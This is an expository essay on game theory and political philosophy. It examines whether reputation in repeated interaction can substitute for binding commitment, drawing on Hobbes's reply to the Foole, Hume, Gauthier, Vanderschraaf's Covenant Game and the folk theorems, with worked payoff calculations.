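# Reputation in repeated interaction as a maximizer's substitute for commitment

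## Promises, threats and what commitment would add

A promise is valuable to its recipient only if the promiser will keep it when the time comes, and a threat deters only people who expect the threatener to carry it out. Both are hard to believe when they come from a maximizer, an agent that at every moment chooses the action with the highest expected utility from then on. Once the other side has delivered, keeping a promise usually leaves the maximizer worse off than breaking it, and carrying out a threat that has already failed usually leaves it worse off too. A maximizer will therefore do neither, and people who know this will not help it in exchange for a promise or give in to its threats.

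Commitment would solve the problem, because an agent that could bind itself in advance to an action would carry it out even when doing so was no longer in its interest. Most agents cannot bind themselves in most of their dealings, but they do meet each other again, and an agent that will need others' trust later has an ordinary forward-looking reason to deserve it now. Hobbes and Hume both relied on versions of this idea. Game theorists later worked out when this reason is strong enough and how far it falls short of a real commitment.

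### The harvest and the lane

Gauthier (1994), in *Assure and Threaten*, illustrates the problem with a story adapted from Hume. One farmer's crops will be ready next week and her neighbour's a week after that. Both do better if they bring in the two harvests together than if each works alone. The neighbour will help her next week if he expects her to help him in return. But once he has helped and her crops are in, she only loses by helping with his. She would still be better off than if she had harvested alone, but she does even better by staying at home.

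Gauthier sets up the example so that the farmer doesn't have to think about next year or what the other neighbours will say. She is selling the farm after the harvest and retiring to Florida, where she is unlikely to run into anyone from the district. She also has no particular feeling for her neighbour. He can see as well as she can that she will have no reason to return his help, so he never helps her, and both of them harvest alone.

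The would-be cheat also loses. She would gladly give her neighbour a sincere assurance and honour it, because she would end up better off. Gauthier supposes that she is a poor liar and that her neighbour is a good judge of sincerity, so only a sincere assurance will work. But she cannot sincerely assure him that she will do something when she knows she will have sufficient reason not to do it.

His second story is about a threat. Two farms share a lane to the public road, and the farmer at the far end plans to stop doing his part of the upkeep because the nearer farmer also needs the lane and will maintain it alone if she must. She threatens to let it go to ruin. If he believed her, he would keep working, because a ruined lane would be worse for him than doing the work. But if he ignores her, she would rather maintain the lane alone than have none. He can see that, so he stops.

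The two cases differ in when the bill arrives. A promise that succeeds leaves the promiser facing the costly act, while a threatener pays only when the threat fails. Gauthier thinks the difference matters for what rationality requires. He proposes that a rational agent should assess whole courses of action, and on that test the first farmer should return the help, since promising and honouring the promise beats harvesting alone. The same test gives no support to carrying out the failed threat, which leaves the second farmer worse off than if she had never made it. (He goes on to ask whether a general policy of threatening might fare better.)

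The dispute over whether to accept this revision is about rationality itself. The maximizer rejects it and remains, in Gauthier's phrase, "relentlessly forward-looking". But if the parties will keep dealing with each other, the future consequences it considers can change.

### How patient is patient enough?

The stage game is the single interaction that players repeat. The most studied stage game is the prisoner's dilemma, in which each of two players either cooperates or defects without seeing the other's choice. In *On the Determinants of Cooperation in Infinitely Repeated Games*, a survey of laboratory experiments, Dal Bó and Fréchette (2016) rescale every such game so that mutual cooperation pays 1 and mutual defection pays 0. Two numbers then describe the remaining payoffs: g, the gain from defecting on a cooperator, and l, the loss from cooperating with a defector. For example, a game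 with raw payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 becomes one with g = 1 and l = 1/2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −l, 1+g |
| **Defect** | 1+g, −l | 0, 0 |

The row player's payoff comes first. Both g and l are positive. Wolitzky (2022), in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, also assumes that g is less than 1 + l, so the players cannot do better than mutual cooperation by taking turns exploiting each other. In a single round, defection is better whatever the other player does, since 1 + g exceeds 1 and 0 exceeds −l. Two maximizers therefore get 0 each, although they would get 1 each if both cooperated.

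When the players repeat the game, the discount factor δ, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight they give next round's payoff relative to this round's. A payoff two rounds away has weight δ². δ reflects both impatience and the chance that there will be no next round, so it is zero for a player who will retire after this one. In the experiments that Dal Bó and Fréchette collect, δ is the probability that the game continues, so a δ of 0.75 means the game lasts four rounds on average.

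Suppose the other player follows grim trigger, a strategy of cooperating until anyone defects and then defecting forever. A maximizer can then compare two plans.

1. Cooperating in every round yields 1 + δ + δ² + …, which sums to 1/(1−δ).
2. Defecting now yields 1+g in this round. The other player defects from then on, the best reply is to defect as well, and every later round yields 0. The total is 1+g.
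3. Cooperating is at least as good if 1/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g. Multiplying both sides by 1−δ gives 1 ≥ (1+g)(1−δ), and rearranging gives **δ ≥ g/(1+g)**.

Delaying the defection does not change the comparison, because after any run of mutual cooperation the rest of the game is the same as it was at the start.

With g = 1, the threshold is one half. At δ = 1/2, permanent cooperation and defection are each worth 2. At δ = 0.4, cooperation is worth about 1.67 and defection still 2, so a maximizer defects. At δ = 0.9, cooperation is worth 10 and defection 2. Wolitzky gives the condition in a more general form that is often easier to use. The one-round gain from deviating must be no larger than δ/(1−δ) times the deviator's loss in each later round. In the prisoner's dilemma, the gain is g and the loss is 1.

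So far this covers only the temptation to defect first. The threat also has to be credible, because a threat that nobody would carry out should not deter anyone. The usual way to exclude such threats is to look for a subgame-perfect equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no player gains by deviating after any history, including histories the strategies would never produce. The threat to abandon the lane fails this test, because once the neighbour has stopped work, the threatener gains by not carrying it out.

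Grim trigger's threat is credible whenever δ meets the threshold. After a defection, each player expects the other to defect forever, so a player who went back to cooperating would get −l instead of 0 and gain nothing later. A maximizer therefore does best by punishing, and needs no commitment to do so. But this depends heavily on what the players expect of each other. Both would be better off if they forgave the defection and started afresh, and if they expected to do so, the threat would no longer deter them from defecting.

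Meeting the threshold makes cooperation between maximizers possible but does not guarantee it, because always defecting is also an equilibrium at every value of δ. The condition does not include l, even though l should matter to a player who is unsure whether the other will cooperate at all. Dal Bó and Fréchette find that meeting the threshold does not ensure that most subjects cooperate.

### What a binding promise is worth to a firm

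The prisoner's dilemma is symmetric, which makes it awkward for measuring what commitment would add for one party. *Reputations in Repeated Games* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2013) uses an asymmetric example called the product-choice game. A firm chooses high or low effort. A customer, without seeing the effort, chooses a customized or standard product. Each payoff pair lists the firm's payoff first.

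| | Custom product | Standard product |
|---|---|---|
| **High effort** | 2, 3 | 0, 2 |
| **Low effort** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Low effort earns the firm one unit more whatever the customer buys. If the customer puts the probability of high effort at p, the custom product is worth 3p to her and the standard one 2p + (1−p), or 1+p, so she buys the custom product only if p is at least one half. If there is only one sale and she knows the firm is a maximizer, p is zero. She buys the standard product, the firm puts in low effort, and each gets 1.

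Suppose instead that the firm can publicly bind itself to high effort before the customer chooses. She now buys the custom product, so the firm earns 2 and she gets 3. Binding itself to low effort would have earned the firm only 1, so high effort is its Stackelberg action. *Reputation Effects in Repeated Games*, a set of lecture slides (Wolitzky, 2024), defines this as the action a player would most like to commit to publicly, given that the other player then responds as well as possible. The firm's payoff from that commitment, 2, is its Stackelberg payoff. The power to commit raises the firm's payoff by one unit per sale. The firm gives up the option of earning 3, but no customer who understood its incentives would have given it that option.

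Repeated sales can replace a binding promise if the firm gives enough weight to future payoffs. Suppose a new customer arrives each period and sees the firm's past effort. Suppose also that customers buy the custom product until the firm first exerts low effort, and the standard product ever after. By cheating, the firm gains 1 today but loses 1 in every later period, so by Wolitzky's condition it keeps its effort high if δ is at least one half.

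But that is only one of many possible outcomes. Mailath and Samuelson report that when the firm is patient enough, every payoff from 1 to 2 is possible in some subgame-perfect equilibrium of the infinitely repeated game. A patient firm may get as much as a simple commitment would bring, which is 2, or only the 1 it gets in a single sale. It cannot get more than 2, though some commitments would be worth more. If a firm could commit to choosing its effort at random, with high effort in slightly over half of its sales and nobody able to tell which, it would still sell the custom product every time and would average close to 2.5.

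### Two senses of reputation

People would naturally say the firm in the repeated game has a reputation for high effort. Mailath and Samuelson point out that "reputation" has two quite different meanings.

In the first sense, a reputation is a record that others reward or punish. Using the word this way doesn't change the game. Players condition their actions on what happened earlier, and "losing one's reputation" means triggering the punishment. On online marketplaces, as Wolitzky describes them, a cheated trader can leave a bad rating, later partners see it, and some of them decline to trade. If later partners ignored the rating, it would deter nobody. On this account, a long clean record doesn't show that a firm is unusually honest. Customers knew from the start that the firm was a maximizer, and after a hundred high-effort sales the game ahead of them is identical to the one they began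 with. They expect high effort because the firm has a reason to supply it, given how other customers will react.

In the second sense, reputation is a belief about the firm's type. Customers think the firm is very probably a maximizer, but there is a small chance that it is a commitment type, which follows a fixed strategy whatever the payoffs, such as always making high effort. Each time customers see high effort when they had thought it unlikely, they become more confident, by Bayes' rule, that the firm is committed. A maximizer can therefore gain by imitating the commitment type, and under suitable conditions even a tiny initial probability of commitment secures a very patient firm nearly its Stackelberg payoff. If effort is visible, one lapse proves that the firm is not the always-high type. In the first sense of reputation, customers would learn nothing new about the firm's type from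 the same lapse, which would matter only because of how they respond.

A binding rule differs from both kinds of reputation because a firm under such a rule cannot make low effort. A maximizer with an excellent reputation of either kind can still do so at any time, and holds back only while the reputation is worth more to it than the gain from low effort. Once the gain is larger, it will do what Mailath and Samuelson call "milking" the reputation.

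The size of the shortfall can sometimes be calculated. In *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, Barro and Gordon (1983) ask whether "reputational forces can substitute for formal rules" in holding down inflation. In their model, a government gains from inflation that the public did not expect, because it lowers unemployment or erodes public debt, but inflation also causes a loss that rises with its square. If the government can bind itself, the best rule is zero inflation, and the loss is 0. If it cannot, and the public knows this, inflation is high but expected, and the loss is some amount k. If the public expects zero inflation and the government surprises it, the government gains k.

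In Barro and Gordon's model, the public punishes surprise inflation by expecting high inflation for one period, then trusts the government again. If the government cheats on the ideal rule of zero inflation, it gains k now and loses k next period, a loss worth only δk today. Because δ is below 1, the government cheats, so reputation can sustain only a laxer rule. The lowest inflation rate it can sustain, where the gain from cheating equals the discounted loss, is (1−δ)/(1+δ) times the rate without any rule. This fraction is a third at δ = 1/2 and about a twentieth at δ = 0.9.

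Much of this shortfall arises because the punishment is mild. If the public never trusted the government again, the government would lose δk/(1−δ) by cheating, and zero inflation would hold for δ ≥ 1/2, the same threshold as in the prisoner's dilemma with g = 1. Barro and Gordon acknowledge that equilibria with other lengths of punishment exist. But the government cannot choose among them alone, because the punishment consists of what the public comes to expect. A government with a binding rule would not need the public to punish it.

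## Hobbes's reply to the Foole

Thomas Hobbes did not expect people to keep agreements merely because they had made them. In chapter 15 of *Leviathan* (1651), "Of Other Laws of Nature", he holds that justice begins only where some power can impose a punishment greater than the benefit people expect from breaking their covenants. A covenant is an agreement that leaves at least one party to perform later. But he also argues that keeping covenants is in a person's own interest, because of what others will do once they know he breaks them.

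Hobbes's opponent is a character he calls the Foole, after the fool in the Psalms who says in his heart that there is no God. The Foole says in his heart, "and sometimes also with his tongue", that there is no such thing as justice. He accepts that covenants exist and that people call it unjust to break them. But he argues that each person's survival and contentment are his own concern, so he may keep a covenant or break it, whichever benefits him. His case is strongest when the prize puts him beyond the reach of anyone he has wronged. Hobbes cites a rule from Coke's commentaries on English law that an heir to the crown who stands condemned for treason still inherits it, and that the condemnation lapses the moment he does. The Foole would say that an heir who kills his father for the throne may be unjust but has done nothing against reason.

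Hobbes first sets aside promises where neither side has any security that the other will perform, because he doesn't count them as covenants. That leaves the cases where the other party has already performed, or where some power will make him perform. The Foole then gets what he bargained for whatever he does, so performing only leaves him worse off. In *Covenants and reputations*, Vanderschraaf (2007) follows the philosopher Gregory Kavka in calling such a breach an offensive violation. A defensive violation is a breach by someone who expects the other side to cheat, and Hobbes does not object to it.

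Hobbes first replies that if an action tends towards a man's destruction as far as anyone can foresee, an unexpected accident that turns it to his benefit doesn't make it wise. This is surely right, but it has little force against a Foole who has good grounds for thinking that nobody will find out, because he isn't relying on an accident.

The first reply is not enough, so Hobbes's argument also depends on the second. In a condition of war nobody can survive by his own strength or wit, so everyone needs confederates. A man who breaks his covenant declares that he thinks it reasonable to do so, and no group that has united for defence will take him in or keep him except "by the error of them that receive him", which he can neither foresee nor count on. He perishes if the group casts him out, and otherwise survives only because others have misjudged their own interests.

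Hobbes first claims only that performing a covenant is "not against reason", which leaves open that cheating is sometimes reasonable too. By the end he claims that cheating is against reason. This second claim is much harder to defend, and most of the later dispute is about whether his argument supports it.

### Hume's farmers and the sensible knave

About ninety years later, David Hume considered the Foole's problem from the position of the party who has to perform first. *Of the obligation of promises*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature* (1740), contains the story on which Gauthier based his harvest example. Gauthier's farmer is about to retire to Florida, but Hume's farmers can still expect further dealings, and Hume's solution depends on these. I learn to do you a service without any affection for you, he writes, because I foresee that you will return it in the hope of another,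 and to keep up the same exchange of services "with me or with others".

Hume also explains how a promise differs from an announced resolution. Announcing a resolution gives a person no new motive to carry it out, since people may drop their resolutions. But whoever uses the conventional form of words for a promise "subjects himself to the penalty of never being trusted again in case of failure", which gives him a new reason to perform. In the language of repeated games, this is a grim trigger operated by a whole community, and the promise determines which omissions set it off. Hume thinks people need very little experience of society to learn this. In his account, interest is the first obligation to keep promises, and moral feeling later adds a second.

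Hume recognized that the penalty falls only on someone whose failure others notice. Near the end of *An Enquiry Concerning the Principles of Morals* (1751), he introduces the sensible knave, who agrees that honesty is the best policy as a general rule but "takes advantage of all the exceptions". The knave breaks faith when the gain is considerable and he thinks the breach won't noticeably damage the social order he lives off. Hume warns that such people tend to overreach and lose their reputations altogether, but his main answer appeals to moral feeling. He says that a man whose heart doesn't rebel at such maxims has lost a considerable motive to virtue. Hume doesn't claim that argument can restore that motive, so a maximizer without such feelings has only the risk of being caught to deter him.

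### What exactly is Hobbes claiming?

Many readers find Hobbes's reply hopeless. In *Two Psychological Defenses of Hobbes's Claim Against the "Fool"*, Robson (2015) quotes one of them, Zaitchik, who wondered how Hobbes dared to give it. Whether these readers are right depends on what Hobbes means to establish.

On the most direct reading, Hobbes is making a prudential claim about every case. Lecture notes for the University of Michigan's *Philosophy 433* state it in terms of expected interest. A breach may turn out well, but it can never be the choice with the best expected result. This fits the first reply, but as a universal claim it is almost certainly false. Suppose a breach gains G, others discover it with probability q, and discovery brings a loss of L. The breach has a positive expected gain whenever G is greater than qL, and nothing in Hobbes's argument prevents q from being small.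 Kavka made this objection, and Robson thinks it the most compelling one. Robson adds the case of a man with three months to live who can cheat on a contract undetected and has a good use for the money. Hobbes seems to have no good answer to him. The best defence is that L is enormous, since the outcast in Hobbes's story dies. That rules out a great many breaches but not all of them, and how large the gain must be to justify a breach is a separate question.

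Kavka proposes that Hobbes is recommending a rule. According to notes from the University of Texas, trusting one's judgement case by case may be a mistake when the stakes are high and the evidence is poor, so a prudent person would do better to adopt a general norm of keeping covenants except when doing so threatens his life. This reading explains why Hobbes concludes by calling the keeping of covenants "a rule of reason" that forbids us to destroy ourselves, and why he seems so uninterested in particular profitable breaches.

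A maximizer will follow a rule like this as long as he can't tell the good opportunities to break it from the traps. If he has excellent evidence that a breach is safe and profitable, he no longer has the reason he had for adopting the rule, and he will break it. He might even have included the exception from the start. A defender of the rule can reply that people are far too quick to think they have found such an opportunity. That is true of people, but the argument then depends on the agent's poor judgement and gets weaker as his judgement improves.

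Jean Hampton reads Hobbes as defending a position closer to the direct claim, with a long horizon. In her view, keeping a covenant and pursuing one's interest coincide once a person counts the future cooperation he would lose by a breach. Those who break covenants in the state of nature, the condition without government, do so largely because they are shortsighted. This comes close to the repeated prisoner's dilemma and has the same limits, since a far-sighted person whose δ is low because he expects to leave or die is not making a mistake when he defects.

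Kinch Hoekstra thinks commentators have misidentified the Foole. On his reading, as Robson reports it, Hobbes mainly has in mind an explicit Foole, who announces that he will break covenants when it suits him. That man is foolish because nobody will deal with him. Hoekstra also reads Hobbes as holding that a person should serve his own interest when it conflicts with keeping a covenant. Peter Hayes objects that only a silent Foole is worth arguing against.

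Hobbes's wording gives each of them a little support. He speaks of a man who "declares" that he thinks deceiving his helpers is reasonable, which favors Hoekstra's reading. But his Foole speaks in his heart, and only sometimes with his tongue. When Hobbes writes that a man who breaks his covenant "consequently declareth" that he thinks this reasonable, the breach itself seems to be the declaration. If so, the reply covers a silent Foole once others learn of his first breach, but not one whose breaches stay hidden.

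Robson takes up that harder case, a Foole who conceals his policy and has a long life ahead of him. He argues that the early breaches will weigh on the man's conscience, and that if his conscience then goes numb, he will cheat more often and so have more chances to be caught. Repeated cheating adds to the risk whatever the man feels. If each breach carries a 2 per cent risk of discovery, the chance of being caught at least once in fifty breaches is about 64 per cent. A careful maximizer will therefore cheat rarely and for high stakes, as the sensible knave does. Guilt may well deter most people, but it works by changing what they want, so appealing to it doesn't answer someone who feels none.

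Another possible reading, from Lovett, is that Hobbes is recommending prudent self-binding. A person who foresees that he will be tempted has a reason now to put the choice out of his own reach. As advice, I find this more attractive than the rule reading, because it doesn't depend on a rule holding by itself under temptation. But it requires commitment again, which most agents lack, and it leaves open what would bind them. In Hobbes's larger theory, the obvious candidate is the sovereign.

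Scholars have not settled on any of these readings. Gilboa (2000), in *Hobbes' Reply to the fool*, criticizes both Kavka's and Hampton's reconstructions but agrees with Hobbes that keeping covenants is rational. *Reason and Justice* traces the contradictory readings to a tension Hobbes never resolved between what John Rawls called the rational (the pursuit of one's own ends) and the reasonable (a willingness to abide by fair terms with others).

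### Gauthier's alternative

All of these readings except the self-binding one leave the Foole free to decide again when his turn comes. Gauthier, in *Morals by Agreement* (1986), thinks this freedom is the problem. He distinguishes a straightforward maximizer, who does whatever benefits him most each time, from a constrained maximizer. The constrained maximizer cooperates with people she expects to cooperate, even when cheating would benefit her more, as long as she expects to do at least as well as she would if nobody cooperated. She defects with everyone else. Gauthier argues that a rational person choosing between these dispositions would choose constraint, because others can to some extent tell which disposition a person has and will decide whether to cooperate accordingly.

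His comparison can be stated in the payoffs of the prisoner's dilemma. Let r be the proportion of constrained maximizers in the population. When two of them meet, they recognize each other and cooperate with probability s. When a constrained maximizer meets a straightforward one, with probability e it mistakes the other for a fellow cooperator and is exploited. In every other meeting both sides defect and get 0.

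1. A constrained maximizer expects rs from her own kind and loses (1−r)el to the others.
2. A straightforward maximizer gets 1+g whenever he fools a constrained one, so he expects re(1+g).
3. Constraint pays better if **s/e > 1 + g + l(1−r)/r**.

With g = l = 1 and half the population constrained, people must be more than three times as likely to recognize a fellow cooperator as to be taken in by a cheat. If only a tenth are constrained, the ratio has to exceed eleven.

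The calculation includes no later rounds, so constrained maximization could support cooperation between strangers who will never meet again, where reputation fails. But it requires them to be able to read each other's dispositions. It also requires the agent to take the worse option when it is time to act. The usual objection is that the benefits of having a disposition give nobody a reason to act on it once they have those benefits. A maximizer would like to look constrained and then cheat, and if he is good at it, e rises and the argument for constraint weakens. Gauthier's answer is a rival to Hobbes's as I have been reading it, because the person it describes has stopped maximizing by the time he chooses.

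### Does the reply make the sovereign unnecessary?

Hobbes wanted to persuade his readers that they need a sovereign with the power to enforce covenants. But if the threat of a bad reputation is enough to keep rational people honest, it is not clear why they would need one. Vanderschraaf attributes this objection to Hampton and Kavka. It also applies to Gauthier, though he accepts the consequence, which Hobbes can't do.

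One way out is that Hobbes restricts his claim at the start of the reply, arguing only that the second party should perform once the first has. He can still say that nobody in the state of nature dares to go first. This doesn't work alone, because a first party who accepts the reply will conclude that the second has good reason to perform, and so will go first. She will hold back only if she doubts that the second party sees his own long-run interest. If there are enough of Hampton's shortsighted people, going first is dangerous even where most people would have kept faith, and a sovereign's punishments give the shortsighted a reason to perform that they can see.

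The reply also assumes a lot about the society that does the excluding. Someone who breaks a covenant loses his place in a group that has united "for peace and defence", but only if the group knows what he did and agrees to shut him out. Hobbes doesn't explain how people without a government would do either, though his argument depends heavily on both, as its formal version shows.

### The Covenant Game

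Vanderschraaf models a community whose members meet in pairs that may change from round to round. Each member can perform (keep the agreement), double-cross, or boycott (refuse to make an agreement).

| | Other performs | Other double-crosses | Other boycotts |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Perform** | 1, 1 | −l, 1+g | 0, 0 |
| **Double-cross** | 1+g, −l | −c, −c | 0, 0 |
| **Boycott** | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

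Here c is at least 0 and less than l. If c is 0, the four cells without a boycott form a prisoner's dilemma. The game includes the boycott as a third option because Hobbes and Hume both threaten the cheat with being shunned, and neither suggests cheating him back. The boycott also makes guilt easier to recognize. Punishment in the Covenant Game is always a boycott, so a double-cross is always an offence, whereas an onlooker who sees someone defect in a prisoner's dilemma can't tell whether it is an offence or a punishment.

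In a single round, the game goes as the Foole would predict. Double-crossing never does worse than performing, so neither maximizer expects the other to perform. If c is positive, both do best to stay at home.

Under Vanderschraaf's "Humean strategy" for the repeated game, a player performs with the innocent and boycotts the guilty. Everyone starts out innocent. A person becomes guilty by failing to perform with an innocent partner or by making any covenant with a guilty one. The calculation below uses x for the chance of being matched in any given round.

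1. Someone who keeps to the strategy expects x per round, worth x/(1−δ) in total.
2. Someone who double-crosses gets 1+g at once. Everybody boycotts him from then on, so he gets nothing more.
3. The strategy is at least as good if x/(1−δ) ≥ 1+g, which rearranges to **δ ≥ (1+g−x)/(1+g)**.

At x = 1 this is the grim-trigger threshold g/(1+g). So with a match in every round, a community of strangers can sustain as much cooperation as a fixed pair if everyone always knows who is guilty.

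Suppose next that a violation becomes public only with probability q. If it doesn't, everyone goes on cooperating with the offender, including his victim. Cooperating is in the victim's interest because if he boycotts someone whom the rest of the community believes innocent, the next public announcement of guilt may be about him. The bound becomes **δ ≥ (1+g−x)/(1+g−x+qx)**, whose right-hand side approaches 1 as q approaches 0.

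Both bounds are sufficient, but for x below 1 they are stricter than necessary. They use x as the honest player's payoff in the round of the temptation, when he already has a partner and would get 1 by performing. With the payoff for performing in that round set to 1, cheating gains g and loses an expected qx in each later round, so the exact threshold is g/(g+qx). The numbers for g = 1 follow.

| Chance of a match (x) | Chance of publicity (q) | Vanderschraaf's bound on δ | Exact threshold |
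|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.833 |
| 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.947 | 0.909 |

Either way, someone who deals with others only one round in five needs to care about the future far more than someone who deals every round, and even more if others might not find out how that person behaved.

The threat is also not quite credible. Vanderschraaf proves that the Humean strategy is an equilibrium, but not that it is subgame-perfect. Under his strategy, outcasts still offer to perform with innocent people. An innocent person who meets an outcast is supposed to boycott him and get 0, but could double-cross him and get 1+g, and near the bound that is worth becoming guilty for. This can be fixed by having outcasts stop making covenants too. Then nobody gains by approaching them, and the innocent lose nothing by boycotting them.

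The assumption about knowledge is harder to repair. The Humean strategy requires the identities of the guilty to be common knowledge: everyone knows who they are, knows that everyone else knows, and so on. Vanderschraaf suggests that a clan that meets regularly could achieve this, as could a larger society with a reliable judge and a reliable way of publishing the verdicts. In the later *The Invisible Foole* (2009), he gives the example of credit bureaus, which let merchants refuse a customer they have never met because he left debts unpaid elsewhere. Without some such institution, the argument may fail. When he simulated communities that relied on gossip, Fooles who lied about their victims often did better than people who kept their agreements.

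This gives Hobbes a new reply to the objection about the sovereign. He says that people in the state of nature have no letters and no navigation, so they can hardly keep a public record of who has cheated whom. They need a civil society before reputation can deter cheating. But that society might only have to publish reliable information, and Vanderschraaf points out that it might never have to punish anyone by force. That would be a much smaller state than the one Hobbes argued for.

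Even with perfect information, the theorem doesn't refute the Foole. Brian Skyrms, whose argument Vanderschraaf develops, notes that it shows only that keeping faith can be consistent with prudence, not that prudence requires it. If the Foole's neighbours never perform, he has no reason to perform either. If they perform unconditionally, he should exploit them. And since everyone slips eventually, a community that strictly followed the Humean strategy would end with everybody guilty and nobody dealing with anyone. Robert Sugden's forgiving version, in which an offender regains his innocence by performing for a set number of rounds while others punish him, avoids this outcome and is also an equilibrium when δ is high enough. Hobbes simply assumes that the Foole lives among people who reward performance and punish breach, which may well be true but isn't guaranteed by the Foole's own rationality.

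### The Invisible Foole

All of this assumes that a breach might become known. In Plato's *Republic*, a shepherd in Lydia finds a ring that makes him invisible and uses it to kill the king and take the throne. Vanderschraaf gives the ring to Hobbes's Foole and adds the power to appear to be someone else. The Invisible Foole can make a covenant while disguised as another person, collect the benefit and vanish, and the community will blame the wrong person. He doesn't believe in God or care about the health of his soul. He is the sensible knave without the risk of discovery. Someone who buys goods with a stolen card number is in a fairly similar position.

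Vanderschraaf has two replies, and both try to find a future loss that the ring doesn't prevent. The first is that the ring might stop working. Suppose the community forgives ordinary offenders after one round of penance but never forgives anyone it finds to have used a ring, and the chance of discovery in each round is q. A single use exposes the Foole to discovery for the rest of his life, and further uses add nothing to the penalty, so he should use the ring either never or at every opportunity. In a simplified version with a match every round, constant cheating is worth (1+g)/(1−δ(1−q)) and honesty is worth 1/(1−δ), so honesty does at least as well if δ ≥ g/(g+q). With g = 1, δ has to be at least about 0.91 if the chance of discovery is 10 per cent per round, and at least about 0.99 if it is 1 per cent.

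This reply changes the story, and the Foole may insist that his ring will never fail. The other reply assumes it won't and relies on indirect punishment. Each time a member of the community suffers an unexplained betrayal, there is some chance that he loses patience and stops performing with anyone. The people he then disappoints may do the same. The Foole can't be identified, but his betrayals can bring down the practice he is exploiting, and he would lose from its collapse like everyone else. In an appendix to the *Enquiry*, Hume similarly compares justice to a vault, where every stone would fall without the others, and benevolence to a wall, which rises with each stone that anyone adds.

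For each reply, Vanderschraaf states that a high enough δ makes honesty an equilibrium (the first also needs a high enough q), citing an unpublished manuscript for the proofs. He acknowledges that neither reply is decisive, because the Invisible Foole has no particular reason to expect his neighbours to be so unforgiving. I think the second reply has a further weakness in large communities. The sensible knave supposed only that one man's breaches would not bring down the system of justice, not that they did no harm. In a society of millions, he would usually be right.

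## What the folk theorems prove

Vanderschraaf's results about covenants all show that keeping faith can be an equilibrium if people care enough about the future. Game theorists have proved something similar for almost every repeated game and almost every pattern of behaviour in it. They call these results folk theorems because the original one circulated unpublished among them in the 1950s. The versions below assume that the game has no known last round and that every player sees what the others did.

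### Which payoffs can players reach?

A folk theorem is about the average payoffs that players can get in equilibrium. A player's average here is the discounted total multiplied by 1−δ, so a payoff of 1 in every round averages 1 whatever δ is.

The averages have to be feasible, meaning that some mixture of the stage game's outcomes produces them. In *Repeated games for multiagent systems*, Burkov and Chaib-draa (2013) draw the feasible averages for a prisoner's dilemma with g = l = 1/2 (in this scale). These averages fill a diamond with corners at (1, 1), (0, 0), (1.5, −0.5) and (−0.5, 1.5). Players can reach a point inside the diamond by switching between outcomes over time, or by letting a public coin toss decide what they do in each round.

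Each player must also get more than his minmax payoff, the lowest payoff the others can hold him to when he plays his best reply. In the prisoner's dilemma this is 0, because the worst the other player can do is defect, and the best reply to that is to defect too. No equilibrium can give a player less than his minmax payoff, since he could do better by playing his best reply to whatever the others are about to do.

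### From an empty threat to a credible one

According to the folk theorem of the 1950s, if δ is close enough to 1, then for every feasible set of average payoffs above the minmax payoffs, some Nash equilibrium produces it. In a Nash equilibrium no player gains by changing his own strategy, but the threats that deter him need not be credible. In the proof, players take the actions that produce the desired averages, and if one of them deviates, the others hold him to his minmax payoff for ever. If he is patient enough, he loses more in later rounds than he gains from deviating.

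But holding someone to his minmax payoff can lower the punishers' own payoffs. Once he has deviated, maximizers may prefer to drop the punishment. Gauthier's second farmer, for example, would rather maintain the lane than let it go to ruin.

Friedman (1971), in *A Non-cooperative Equilibrium for Supergames*, avoided the problem with a milder threat. After a deviation, everyone switches permanently to an equilibrium of the one-shot game. This threat is credible because each player is then making his best reply in every round. Grim trigger is the familiar example. The theorem is weaker, though, because it covers only average payoffs that give every player more than the one-shot equilibrium does. This restriction excludes nothing in the prisoner's dilemma, where mutual defection gives both players exactly their minmax payoffs. In games where players can hurt each other more than they do in the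 one-shot equilibrium, Friedman's threat does not use the harsher punishments.

Fudenberg and Maskin (1986), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Discounting or with Incomplete Information*, showed how to make the harsher punishments credible. With two players, every feasible pair of average payoffs that gives each player more than their minmax payoff can arise in a subgame-perfect equilibrium if δ is high enough. With three or more players, the same holds under a condition on the payoffs.

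Robert Aumann and Lloyd Shapley, and separately Ariel Rubinstein, had already proved this for players who do not discount the future. In their equilibria, the others punish an offender for just long enough to wipe out his gain. They also punish anyone who fails to punish him, anyone who fails to punish that person, and so on. With discounting, these threats can fail. In one of Fudenberg and Maskin's examples, a punisher gets −2 in every round in which he holds the offender to 0. Making him punish therefore takes a bigger threat than deterring the offence did, and making the other player carry out that threat takes a bigger one still. Lengthening a punishment eventually adds almost nothing to it, because distant rounds count for so little.

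Fudenberg and Maskin's solution for two players needs only one punishment. After any deviation, each player holds the other to his minmax payoff for a fixed number of rounds, and then both resume their original play. If either shirks during the punishment, it restarts.

### A punishment that costs the punisher

In a prisoner's dilemma with g = 5 and l = 5, played with δ = 0.8, grim trigger fails because it needs a δ of at least 5/6, or about 0.833. No other threat would work either, because a defector gets 6 at once and can secure at least 0 in every later round. He averages at least 0.2 × 6 = 1.2, which is more than the 1 he gets by cooperating.

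In a variant of the game, both players have a third action, punish. It is a form of defection that, compared with ordinary defection, lowers the payoff of the player who uses it by 1 and the other player's payoff by 2.

| | Other cooperates | Other defects | Other punishes |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 1, 1 | −5, 6 | −7, 5 |
| **Defect** | 6, −5 | 0, 0 | −2, −1 |
| **Punish** | 5, −7 | −1, −2 | −3, −3 |

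In a single round no maximizer would punish, because defecting always gives him a payoff 1 higher than punishing. Mutual defection is still the only one-shot equilibrium, and grim trigger still needs a δ of at least 5/6. But the minmax payoff has fallen from 0 to −2, since −2 is the best a player can get against someone who punishes.

Suppose both players cooperate until one of them does anything else. They then punish each other for two rounds, at −3 each, and return to cooperation. If either fails to punish, the two rounds start again.

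1. At the start of the punishment, a player who goes through with it averages 0.2 × (−3) + 0.16 × (−3) + 0.64 × 1 = **−0.44**.
2. A player who defects while the other cooperates gets 6 and then faces the punishment. He averages 0.2 × 6 + 0.8 × (−0.44) = **0.848**, against **1** from cooperating.
3. A player who shirks in the first round of punishment does best to defect, which gives him −2 instead of −3 but restarts the two rounds. He averages 0.2 × (−2) + 0.8 × (−0.44) = **−0.752**, against **−0.44** from punishing.
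4. In the second round, punishing is worth 0.2 × (−3) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, while shirking is still worth −0.752.

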